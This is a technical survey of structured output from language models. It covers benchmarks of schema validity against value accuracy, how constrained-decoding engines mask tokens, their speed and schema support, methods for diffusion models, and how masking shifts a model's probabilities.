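### Valid records with wrong values

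Singh and colleagues measured validity and accuracy separately for 21 models, the newest from early 2026. Each model had to answer questions by filling in a record from a source. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 transcripts of scanned pages and 115 transcripts of meetings. The models received only text, so their skill at reading images or recognising speech did not affect the comparison. The researchers switched reasoning off, or used its lowest setting where a provider did not allow that. The table shows the results for four of the models on the Wikipedia passages.

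| Model | Valid outputs | Values exactly right | Records entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.4 almost never violated the schema, but more than half of its records differed from the reference somewhere. Because an invalid output scores zero for its values, both invalid formatting and wrong values lower the score in the exact-values column. Dividing that score by the validity rate gives the accuracy among valid outputs, about 83% for GPT-5.4 and 81% for GPT-OSS-20B. Invalid outputs therefore account for nearly all of the gap between the two models' scores in that column.

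The best score for exact values was 67.2% on scanned pages and 23.7% on meetings. These numbers exaggerate how often the models were wrong, because exact matching rejects paraphrases, such as "First of December" for "December 1st", and items in a list must also come in the same order. With partial credit for shared words, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the leader on meetings, rises from 23.7% to 46.4%. Other mismatches are real errors. One meeting had set a target market of 15 to 35 years, and a model recorded "25 to 35", a value that no schema check would catch. (Singh and colleagues work for a company with its own model in the ranking, in sixth place overall.)

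They also tested whether enforcing the schema improves the values, using three models on the meeting transcripts.

| Model | Valid, prompt only | Valid, enforced | Values right, prompt only | Values right, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Value accuracy rose and fell with validity because enforcement changed how many records counted as valid. Among valid outputs, enforcement changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for each model.

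*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) found a less favourable trade-off with older models. The researchers tested 22 open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o for reference, on 995 workplace emails such as sick notes and IT support requests. GPT-4o wrote the emails from finished records, and the researchers checked them by hand, so the correct answers were known in advance. The table sums the results across all models in three of the five settings.

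| Setting | Records fully correct | Wrong or extra values | Missing fields or values | No usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema enforced | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Both | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Adding enforcement to the prompt cut unusable outputs from 1,597 to 18 and more than halved missing values. But wrong values rose by 46%, and the number of fully correct records fell slightly. Part of the rise occurred because values can be counted only in outputs that parse. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model almost always gave parseable output under both settings, and its fully correct records still fell from 433 to 364. Enforcement without a description in the prompt did worst of the three settings, probably because the model had no instructions about what belonged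 in each field.

The top two models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, got only about 52% of the records entirely right. As in the other benchmark, some of the differences may be harmless, since a field such as the description of an IT problem has no single correct wording.

*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites another study in which hard schema constraints increased both validity and the number of answers that were valid but wrong. Someone who looked only at the validity rate would see an improvement.

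### What enforcement repairs in small models

Small models break formats more often, so they should gain the most from constraints. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Each model produced between 11 and 14 valid outputs without constraints, and all 14 with either of two constrained-decoding programs.

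Some of the content improved too. Without the constraint, two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or "$4.98", where the schema required a number. When the constraint allowed only numeric tokens, both models wrote the correct amounts, so their earlier error was only in the type.

Another task required two function calls (requests for other software to do something), first to search the web and then to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without constraints. The schema required at least one call, so the output was valid. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one of the constraint programs and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring program checked that the email had a body but not what the body contained.

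A stricter schema could have required a second call, but it could not have ensured a sensible email. The examples show that empty or incomplete outputs can pass, but the study's 14 hand-made tasks are too few to estimate reliably how often they do, since a single task changes a model's validity rate by seven percentage points.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the same problem in models that turn customers' requests into orders. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma-2-2B both produced 100% valid output, but only 81.3% of GPT-OSS 120B's orders and 2.0% of Gemma-2-2B's had the correct meaning. Enforcing the schema raised Llama-3.1-8B's valid output from 68.7% to 100%, but only 36.0% of its orders were correct.

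Model size only partly explains such failures. In *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, models below 4 billion parameters lost more accuracy to badly formatted output than to misreading. Some returned a copy of the schema instead of a record, and two others built the right structure but left 27% and 52% of the fields empty. A 2-billion-parameter model trained specifically for extraction never copied the schema and got 90.8% of values exactly right. In *From Pixels to Structure* (2026), three instruction-trained models of roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters produced valid JSON about 95% to 100% of the time, while some models built for reading text from images did so far less often, even after fine-tuning.

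Some small models produce usable output only when a schema is enforced. In *Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs*, Zinnen, Mund and colleagues (2026) turned scans of historical German sales catalogues into records. The compressed models they ran on their own hardware produced no valid JSON from a prompt alone. For three larger models, enforcing the schema changed the output's similarity to the correct records by −0.02 to +0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

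### Models tested since mid-2026

Few figures have been published for the newest models. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) has the most recent, from tests of nine models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Of 3,997 prompt-only attempts, including retries, 1,126 were invalid. The rate differed greatly between models. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 needed only 3.04 attempts on average to complete three steps.

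Interfaze, Singh and colleagues' company, has also extended its benchmark. *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* lists GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 among the additions. The *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* shows every frontier model above 95% validity and repeats the finding that enforcing the schema barely changes the accuracy of the values.

Long documents remain difficult. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues at LlamaIndex published an unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, with 370 business documents, and ran 14 systems on it in June and July 2026. The scores below are F1 over extracted values instead of phrases.

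| System | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages | Tables of over 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 27.9 | 1.5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 87.8 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, run in structured-output mode, lost points mainly because it omitted entire records rather than misreading them. A schema seldom states how many rows a table has, so a list that stops after the first few pages can still be valid. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code can write and run a program to work through the file, which makes their output far more complete on long tables, but they cost 16 to 28 cents a page, compared with a cent or less for a single model call. LlamaIndex's own product came first overall, with 95.6, so an independent test would be useful.

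### Telling an omission from an invention

A missing row is an omission, which needs a different remedy from an invented value. JSON can distinguish an omitted field from an explicitly empty one, which it marks with the value null. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish three states: a field may hold a value, hold null, or be absent from the output. The discount field in an invoice schema, for example, could be in any of these states.

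| The invoice | The output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gives a 10% discount | has no discount field | omission |
| gives a 10% discount | discount: 15 | wrong value |
| mentions no discount | discount: null | correct |
| mentions no discount | discount: 10 | invention |

This works only if somebody has established that the invoice mentions no discount. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset that a language model helped extract from articles on an industrial coating process, had no such answer key. When a field was absent from an output, the article might not have reported the measurement, or the model might have missed it. *HUGO-CS* initially marked every article whose output lacked a field for people to label again.

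Benchmarks also differ in how they score an absent field. In LlamaIndex's benchmark, Zhang and colleagues count it as null, so a model gets credit for leaving out a blank field. Tenckhoff and colleagues count null as a missing value, which suits their emails because each contains all the information its record needs.

*EviBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding products from incomplete or conflicting evidence, turns these distinctions into a hallucination rate:

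hallucination rate = valid outputs with at least one violation / all valid outputs

A violation is an answer where the model should have abstained, a citation of a source that the model did not have, or an incorrect value. The hallucination rate leaves out invalid outputs, so it can mislead in the same way as parsing scores that skip malformed trees. If 20 of 100 documents lack the requested value and a model breaks the format on those 20, it can score a hallucination rate of zero. *EviBench* therefore reports the validity rate alongside the hallucination rate.

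A model may not use null even when it is allowed. Usman repeated the test in which replies were hidden, this time with constrained decoding that permitted null or "insufficient evidence". In 40 trials each, five open-weight models never used that option for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. Two of them sometimes used it for a less important field, the level of controversy, so they were able to produce it.

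In Usman's test with the untranscribed customer call, Claude Opus 4.8 responded more usefully by ignoring the required schema and returning its own small JSON record, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program could easily read that record, but a schema check rejects it and accepts GPT-5.5's record of the same call, which contains an invented customer sentiment.

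## How does constrained decoding guarantee a well-formed output?

Constrained decoding checks a record as the model writes it, whereas a validator can only accept or reject a finished record. A separate program, called the engine, takes rules from a schema or grammar and applies them before the model chooses each token.

### One token at a time

Most engines run the same loop, which Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, set out in general form:

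1. The engine updates its parser state with the token that the model has just written.
2. It finds every token after which a complete, valid output is still possible.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. The list of allowed and forbidden tokens is the mask.
4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
5. It chooses a token in the usual way, adds it to the output and returns to the first step, unless the token marks the end.

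Write m(v) = 1 if the mask allows token v and m(v) = 0 if it does not. If P(v) is the model's probability for v, given the input and the output so far, the new probability is

P′(v) = m(v) × P(v) / Σᵤ m(u) × P(u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Softmax returns exactly zero only for a score of minus infinity, so engines give forbidden tokens that score. The proportions among the allowed tokens stay the same, as Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, point out.

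Suppose a model reads "Singapore became independent in 1965" and must write a JSON object with a text field called country, followed by a whole-number field called year. With a compact layout and an invented vocabulary, the loop might run as follows.

| Output so far | Some allowed tokens | Some forbidden tokens | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `Sure` and `[` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `c` and `country` | `year` and `name` | `country` |
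| `{"country` | `"` and `":"` | `,` and `}` | `":"` |
| `{"country":"` | almost any text | a line break | `Singapore` |
| `{"country":"Singapore` | more text, `"` and `","` | `"}` | `","` |
| `{"country":"Singapore","` | `y` and `year` | `country` | `year` |
| `{"country":"Singapore","year` | `"` and `":` | `":"` | `":` |
| `{"country":"Singapore","year":` | `19` and `196` | `"` and `null` | `196` |
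| `{"country":"Singapore","year":196` | digits and `}` | `,` and `"` | `5` |
| `{"country":"Singapore","year":1965` | digits and `}` | the end marker | `}` |
| the complete object | the end marker | everything else | the end marker |

The token `":"` is legal after `country` but not after `year`, because it would begin a text value where the schema requires a number. Suppose that, just before the number, the model gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.60, `196` 0.30, `19` 0.08 and `null` 0.02. The quotation mark is the most likely token and would make the year text, so the engine masks it, along with `null`. The engine then divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.38, which gives `196` a probability of 0.79 and `19` a probability of 0.21.

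In the second step, the engine must check that the output can still reach a proper end, not only that the text has broken no rule so far. For the earlier table with the columns name and continent, `SELECT re` is a good start for an SQL query, but no permitted column begins with "re", so an engine that allowed it would have no valid way to continue. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) formally defines a live state as one from which the output can still reach a proper end, and a valid token as one that leads to a live state.

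This test guarantees that the output is valid whenever the model stops by itself. Generation starts with empty text, which can be extended into a valid output if the schema permits any output at all. Every allowed token preserves that possibility, and the engine allows the end marker only after a complete output.

### Lists, patterns and nested formats

Finding the allowed tokens is the slow step, and it takes longer when the rules are more complicated. The simplest rule is a fixed list. Suppose the output must be one of three names, `name`, `continent` or `container`, and the tokeniser splits the last two into `cont` + `inent` and `cont` + `ainer`. A prefix tree, or trie, stores the names token by token and branches where they differ. Its root branches to `name` and `cont`, and after `cont` only `inent` and `ainer` are allowed. The engine reads the mask off the current branch with almost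 no computation, and memory grows with the total length of the names. A trie can hold a very long list, but not an unlimited set such as all whole numbers.

A finite automaton can define which outputs are well-formed. It has a limited number of states, connected by arrows labelled with characters, and the text may end only in states marked as accepting. An arrow can lead back to its own state, so a single state is enough to allow any number of digits. Finite automata recognise the same patterns as regular expressions, the notation programmers use to describe things like dates and phone numbers.

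*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes the method behind Outlines, a widely used open-source engine. Its example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the automaton can read every token except `A`. If the model writes `1`, the same four tokens remain possible. If it writes `.2` instead, only `42` and `1` remain possible, because the number already has its decimal point.

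Checking the whole vocabulary in this way at every step would be slow, since even GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf instead run each token through the automaton in advance, from every state that can read it, and store the results in an index from states to allowed tokens. During generation, the engine looks up the current state in the index, which takes constant time on average regardless of vocabulary size. However, the index has to be built before the first token is generated. With 1,000 states and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this means checking up to 128 million combinations.

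One of the paper's demonstrations also shows that a pattern cannot guarantee a correct answer. Willard and Louf asked a small version of GPT-2 what year Noam Chomsky was born and allowed only four-digit years beginning with 19. The model answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

Finite automata cannot enforce formats with unlimited nesting. An automaton has no memory beyond its current state, so it needs separate states for each level of brackets, which means fixing the maximum depth in advance. A fixed depth is enough for many schemas, which Outlines converts into regular expressions, but not for JSON in general, where lists can nest to any depth.

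A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack. In Dong and colleagues' XGrammar engine, each grammar rule has its own small automaton. When one rule refers to another, for example when a list contains an object, the engine puts its current position on the stack and starts on the inner rule. When the inner rule is complete, the engine takes that position off the stack and continues from there. Because the stack keeps track of the nesting, correct closing doesn't depend on how well the model counts open brackets.

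A stack can have infinitely many different contents, so no index can cover them all. Dong and colleagues found that the engine rarely needs the whole stack. The position on top is enough to determine whether most tokens are allowed, so the engine can compute those answers in advance. The exceptions are tokens that run past the end of the current rule. In the Singapore record, the token `","` first ends a piece of text, and whether its comma may follow depends on what surrounds that text. With a JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, only 1,134 tokens need such a check. Working out in advance what may follow each rule reduces that number to 120.

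Together, these shortcuts cut the time the engine needed to compute one mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018 milliseconds. Storing the precomputed answers made by far the largest difference. The engine also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. As a result, Llama 3.1 8B took 6.3 milliseconds per token with the JSON Schema constraint and 6.2 without it.

Compilation becomes a problem again for agents, which are models that call other software, because the grammar keeps changing. Each request may come with its own dozens or hundreds of tools, each with its own schema. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests that each drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same grammar, but 95.6% of the grammars' parts had occurred before. Their engine therefore stores masks for parts of grammars. It also postpones most of the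 work for each state until the model reaches it. The model can write free text until it produces a tag that names a tool, and the engine then applies only that tool's schema. On realistic sets of tools, compilation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with over 1,000 for the original XGrammar.

### One string, several tokenisations

Grammars describe characters but models write tokens, and *SGLang* (2023), which describes a system for running language models, notes that the two do not correspond one to one. The three characters between the fields of the Singapore record can reach the output in four ways, if the vocabulary contains all the pieces:

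```
one token      ","
two tokens     ",   "
two tokens     "    ,"
three tokens   "    ,    "
```

All four token sequences produce the same text, so a JSON parser cannot distinguish them, but the model assigns them different probabilities. A tokeniser normally splits a given text in only one way, so the training data contained few examples of the other splits, and the model's next predictions may be worse after one of them.

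Naive engines make the model split text into tokens in unusual ways. A JSON grammar treats the quotation mark and the comma as separate symbols. An engine that allows only tokens that fit inside the parser's next symbol therefore forbids the single token `","` and forces the model to write the same text as three tokens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a token that spans several symbols a bridge token.

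The DOMINO engine prepares for bridge tokens before generation starts. For each state of the scanner (the part of a parser that recognises single symbols, such as a number), it works out which sequence of symbols each token would produce and arranges these sequences in a tree. During generation, the parser walks down the tree and cuts off the branches that the grammar forbids at that point. In the paper's example, the grammar describes sums with brackets and the model has written `(12`. The first level of the tree contains further digits, a plus sign and a closing bracket. The token `+1` appears only at the second level, because it contains a plus sign and the start of a new number.

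Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured the effect by having Mistral 7B answer 400 school maths problems in JSON. The model got 41.5% right without constraints, 30.8% with only the first level of the tree, 10.0% with two levels, and 41.8% with the full tree. The difference between the full tree and no constraints is about one problem. The researchers read the outputs and found that missing bridge tokens had forced the model into odd spacing. Llama-2 13B sometimes could not write a list with more than one object because the token it needed was not available.

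They therefore propose that engines should be "minimally invasive", meaning that the constraint must not rule out any valid output the model could produce on its own. An engine that always produces valid JSON can still fail this standard.

A token can also be smaller than a character. Computers store many accented letters and all Chinese characters as several bytes, and a token may contain only some of those bytes. XGrammar's automaton reads bytes instead of characters, so it can stop in the middle of a character and continue with the next token.

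### What the engines cost in time

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six engines on nearly 10,000 JSON schemas from real software. Two belong to OpenAI and Google, and the other four are open source: Outlines, XGrammar, Guidance and the one built into llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Guidance performed best, and several of the paper's authors work on it at Microsoft. The speed comparison used only schemas that every engine being timed could process, because an engine that rejects difficult schemas would otherwise look fast.

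The table gives median times for Llama 3.1 8B on schemas with 30 to 100 fields.

| Engine | Compilation | Until the first token | Per later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 s | 16.7 ms |
| Guidance | 0.01 s | 0.54 s | 7.6 ms |
| llama.cpp | 0.06 s | 0.30 s | 29.1 ms |
| Outlines | 8.05 s | 8.38 s | 46.6 ms |

Guidance was more than twice as fast per token as the model without constraints. Much of the text in a JSON record is fixed in advance. In the Singapore record, for example, `"year":` must follow the first field, so the engine can insert it without running the model. About 31% of the tokens in these outputs were inserted this way. Inserting text can reduce accuracy, because the engine then has to split that text into tokens. In the maths test by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an earlier version of Guidance that filled in fixed templates reduced Mistral's accuracy from 41.5%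 to 34.5%.

XGrammar is not in the table because it did not run with the same underlying software. In a separate test, it compiled schemas in 0.11 to 0.30 seconds, depending on the collection. Outlines took 3.5 to 8.1 seconds on the collections where Geng and colleagues timed it.

More recent measurements rank the tools in the same order but give different times. In Chavan's tests of small models, XGrammar compiled schemas in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, with a maximum of 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema, and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%. XGrammar's compile times range from a few milliseconds to over a second, mainly because Chavan's hand-made schemas are small and the tool sets in Li and colleagues' tests are large. A service that reuses one schema compiles it once and can ignore the difference,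 but if every request has a new schema, eight seconds of compilation is far longer than most answers take to generate.

### Which schemas the engines support

An engine can only guarantee the rules that it has translated correctly. To measure this, Geng and colleagues counted the schemas that an engine accepted without an error, and then the schemas for which the output passed an independent validator. Compilation and generation each had a 40-second limit. The open-source engines ran with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model, so OpenAI's results are not directly comparable with the others. The harder schemas have 100 to 500 fields.

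| Engine | Medium: accepted | Medium: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 38% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 9% | 9% |

Outlines led to valid output for fewer schemas than using no engine, mainly because it was slow. It took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process some common features, such as limits on the length of a list. XGrammar accepted more of the hard schemas than the other engines did, but produced valid output for only 41% of those it accepted.

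A second test explains part of that gap. The official test suite for JSON Schema contains examples of valid and invalid records, sorted by feature into 43 categories. Geng and colleagues fed these records to the open-source engines token by token, without a model, to see which ones each engine would accept. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories, but it accepted at least one invalid record in 38. Outlines failed to compile schemas in 42 categories and accepted invalid records in 8. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and accepted an invalid record in only one.

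When an engine rejects a schema, the developer sees an error at once, but an engine that silently ignores a rule leaves the model to follow it without enforcement, which may work for a long time before it fails. Running an ordinary schema check on the output is therefore sensible even when an engine is supposed to have enforced the schema.

The next table shows which features each engine supported in late 2024, according to its documentation. All of them have probably changed since.

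| Feature | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Text that matches a pattern | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Limits on text length | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Limits on whole numbers | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Schemas that contain themselves | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
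| Exactly one of several options | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| No repeated items in a list | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Some of these gaps only need more programming. For example, a regular expression can describe a range of whole numbers, though it is tedious to write. A ban on repeated items is harder in principle, because the engine would have to compare each new item with all earlier ones, and a stack gives access only to its top.

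### Where the guarantee stops

The loop needs the model's probabilities at every step, but companies that offer models over the internet seldom reveal all of them, so developers depend on the provider's own engine. Geng and colleagues found that in late 2024, OpenAI's engine supported every feature used in 3,403 of 10,206 schemas, and Gemini's did so for 3,401. When these engines accepted a schema, 88% to 100% of outputs were valid, depending on the collection. Geng and colleagues conclude that the providers chose to support only features they could enforce reliably. The tests on long documents showed that providers still refused some large schemas in early 2026.

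If a provider's engine does not support a format, the developer can use a second, smaller model on their own computer. The hosted model first writes an unconstrained answer, called the sketch. The smaller model then receives the input and the sketch, and rewrites the sketch under a constraint. This is possible because the developer has the smaller model's probabilities. The result has the right format, but the smaller model may introduce errors as it copies.

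Chavan suggests that a related method, in which a model conditions on its own unconstrained draft, could help when a constrained model leaves out a function call. But Qwen3-0.6B left out its second call even without constraints, so its draft would have lacked that call too. A draft from a stronger model seems more promising.

The guarantee also assumes that the model finishes. An engine ensures that the output can be completed, but if the output reaches its token limit first, the record is left unfinished. If a text field has no maximum length, the model can keep adding legal tokens to it forever. This may explain why only 96.8% of DOMINO's outputs with Mistral and 92.0% with Llama-2 were well-formed in the maths test, even though the engine enforced a JSON grammar throughout. Limiting the length of text and lists reduces the risk, if the engine supports such limits.

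### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at a time, in any order, over many rounds. This can make them faster, but the loop described above doesn't work for them because it requires every token to the left of the next one to be filled in already.

Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, illustrate the problem with a two-character number. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid, so a full stop is acceptable in either position. But a diffusion model chooses the two characters independently, so it may put a full stop in both positions. Masking each position separately cannot prevent `..` without also excluding `1.` or `.1`.

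Their solution is to choose all positions jointly, using a finite automaton. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the text and computes, for each position i and each state s, the total probability of all valid ways to finish:

β(i, s) = Σᵥ P(v at position i + 1) × β(i + 1, next state after s and v)

At the last position L, β(L, s) is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives `1` and `.` a probability of 1/2 each in both positions. After a `1`, either character completes a number, so the total probability of a valid completion is 1. After a full stop, only `1` does, so the total is 1/2. The algorithm therefore starts with `1` with probability 2/3. It never produces `..`, and it produces each of the three valid texts, `11`, `1.` and `.1`, with probability 1/3.

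These are the correct proportions for a single round of filling in. Dang and Ermon note that the same calculation over all rounds together is infeasible. They reduced the added running time from 114% to 4% by splitting the text into halves that a graphics processor can process in parallel.

The method satisfied the constraint in every output, but its effect on accuracy depended on the task. The table shows results for Dream-7B, an open-weight diffusion model, when it always chose the most probable token.

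| Task | Constraint met without the method | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Function calls in Python format | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Database queries | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |

Dream-7B could often choose the right function but could not write the call in Python format, and the constraint supplied the format. The 100% score on the Countdown puzzles is weak evidence of the model's ability, because the automaton allowed only correct sums that reached the target. For database queries, over a quarter of the outputs had broken the rules. Repairing all of them raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of those queries would evidently have been wrong anyway.

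Finite automata cannot handle unlimited nesting in the output of diffusion language models. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, published the first method for constraining these models to nested formats such as C++ and JSON. It checks whether some text could fill the blanks and make the output valid. To keep the check manageable, it treats each run of blanks as if it could hold any number of tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, show how this leads to dead ends. In C++, the brackets after `for` normally contain two semicolons. If only one blank remains between the brackets, the program can never become valid, but the earlier method accepts the closing bracket because it ignores how many blanks are left.

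Zhang and colleagues' method, LAVE, relies on a diffusion model's ability to predict all positions at once. Whenever the model proposes a token, LAVE uses the model's predictions to fill the blanks to its left in ten different ways, and gives each version to an ordinary parser. LAVE accepts the token if at least one version can still become a valid program. If five proposals in a row fail, it fills the blanks with the last version that passed and continues from there.

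In a preliminary test with Dream-7B on C++ programs with random gaps, ten attempts were enough to find a valid version in 98.1% of cases. With LAVE, 96.0% of that model's C++ programs were syntactically correct, compared with 87.6% for the earlier method and 76.2% without constraints. The share that passed their functional tests rose from 25.6% to 33.5%.

Java was harder, at 90.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the 256-token limit, which was too short for some Java programs. They deliberately ignore the length limit when defining a reliable constraint, as do most researchers working on models that write from left to right. Dang and Ermon include it in their calculation, counting only texts that fit into the available positions. They can therefore guarantee a complete output, but only for formats that a finite automaton can describe.

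## Does masking tokens change what the model would have said?

Masking tokens can change what the model would have said. A mask removes invalid outputs, but it also changes how likely the valid ones are relative to each other, and sometimes reverses which is more likely. But masking never makes a correct answer less likely than it was in free generation, as long as the mask allows that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same.

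### A reversed ranking

Suppose a record has a city field that accepts only "New York" and "Trenton", and the source text mentions an office in Trenton, New Jersey. The model's first token is `New` with probability 0.6 or `Trenton` with probability 0.4. After `New`, the model usually continues with "Jersey", which is not on the list, and continues with "York" with a probability of only 0.1. After `Trenton`, it closes the field with probability 0.9 and otherwise adds the state.

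| Output | Free generation | Valid outputs only, rescaled | Masking at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Trenton | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Anything invalid | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the free probabilities of the two valid outputs divided by their sum, 0.42. This is the conditional distribution, the model's own probabilities given that the output is valid. A developer could sample from it by generating freely and discarding invalid outputs until a valid one appears, which is called rejection sampling. In this example, that takes an average of 1/0.42, or about 2.4, attempts.

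Masking gives a different result. Both first tokens can still lead to a valid output, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. After `New`, it blocks `Jersey` and forces `York`, and the model cannot go back to `Trenton`. If the software always takes the most probable token, the masked output is "New York".

Real models show the effect too. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. With this grammar, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because about half the time the model started with 0 and the grammar then forced four more zeros.

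### Why a permitted correct answer never becomes less likely

In the table, masking raises the probability of both cities compared with free generation. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this always holds for a permitted answer. Fix the prompt x and any reasoning R that comes before the answer. Let y be a correct answer of m tokens that the mask allows, and let Zₜ be the total probability of all allowed tokens at step t on the way to y. Masking divides the probability of each token of y by Zₜ, so

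P_mask(y | x, R) = P(y | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ)

Each Zₜ is at most 1, so dividing by their product cannot lower the probability of y. If the mask blocks a token with nonzero probability at any step, the probability of y rises. For "Trenton", Z₁ is 1 and Z₂ is 0.9, which gives 0.36/0.9 = 0.40. For "New York", the product is 0.1, which gives 0.06/0.1 = 0.60.

The formula also explains the reversed ranking. Conditioning divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, 0.42, so their order stays the same. Masking divides each output's probability by its own product, so an output gains most when the model was likely to write an invalid token along the way. Masking raises the correct answer from 0.36 to 0.40, well short of the 0.86 that conditioning gives, and raises the wrong answer tenfold.

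The theorem implies a limit on the distortion. Masking and conditioning both give each valid output at least the probability it has in free generation, so the two distributions can differ only in how they divide the probability that free generation gives to invalid outputs. In the city example, invalid outputs have 58% of the probability, and masking moves 46 percentage points. GPT-5.4's records were 99.9% valid in Singh and colleagues' Wikipedia test, so a mask that allows exactly the valid outputs could shift at most 0.1% of the probability on average. Distortion is therefore mainly a problem for models that often break the format.

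The theorem has conditions. It treats a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. If a scorer also accepted "Trenton, NJ", free generation would be right with probability 0.40, and masking would gain nothing. The reasoning must also stay fixed. A constraint on the reasoning itself may remove good lines of thought along with bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues show that its effect can then go either way. (Their experiments, which hold the prompt and format fixed, belong with the next section's question about structured answers.)

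Finally, y is a particular sequence of tokens, so the theorem does not cover an engine that permits the right text but forbids the tokens the model normally uses for it. The theorem is therefore consistent with the maths test by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, where masks without bridge tokens lowered Mistral's accuracy.

### Masks that forbid correct programs

With programming languages, the mask often excludes correct answers because few filters cover a whole language. For example, the TypeScript filter that Biagiola and colleagues tested checks grammar and types but does not support imports, programmer-defined types, or forward references (uses of a function before its definition).

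Six models of 2 to 34 billion parameters attempted 159 programming problems with and without the filter. At the lowest temperature, where sampling is least random, all six solved fewer problems with the filter, by 2.8 to 10 percentage points. Qwen-2.5-32B dropped the most, from 82.3% to 72.3%. Runs that hit the time or length limit account for at most 3.5 points of that 10-point drop. Some of the other failures were filter crashes, and some were programs that compiled but did the wrong thing.

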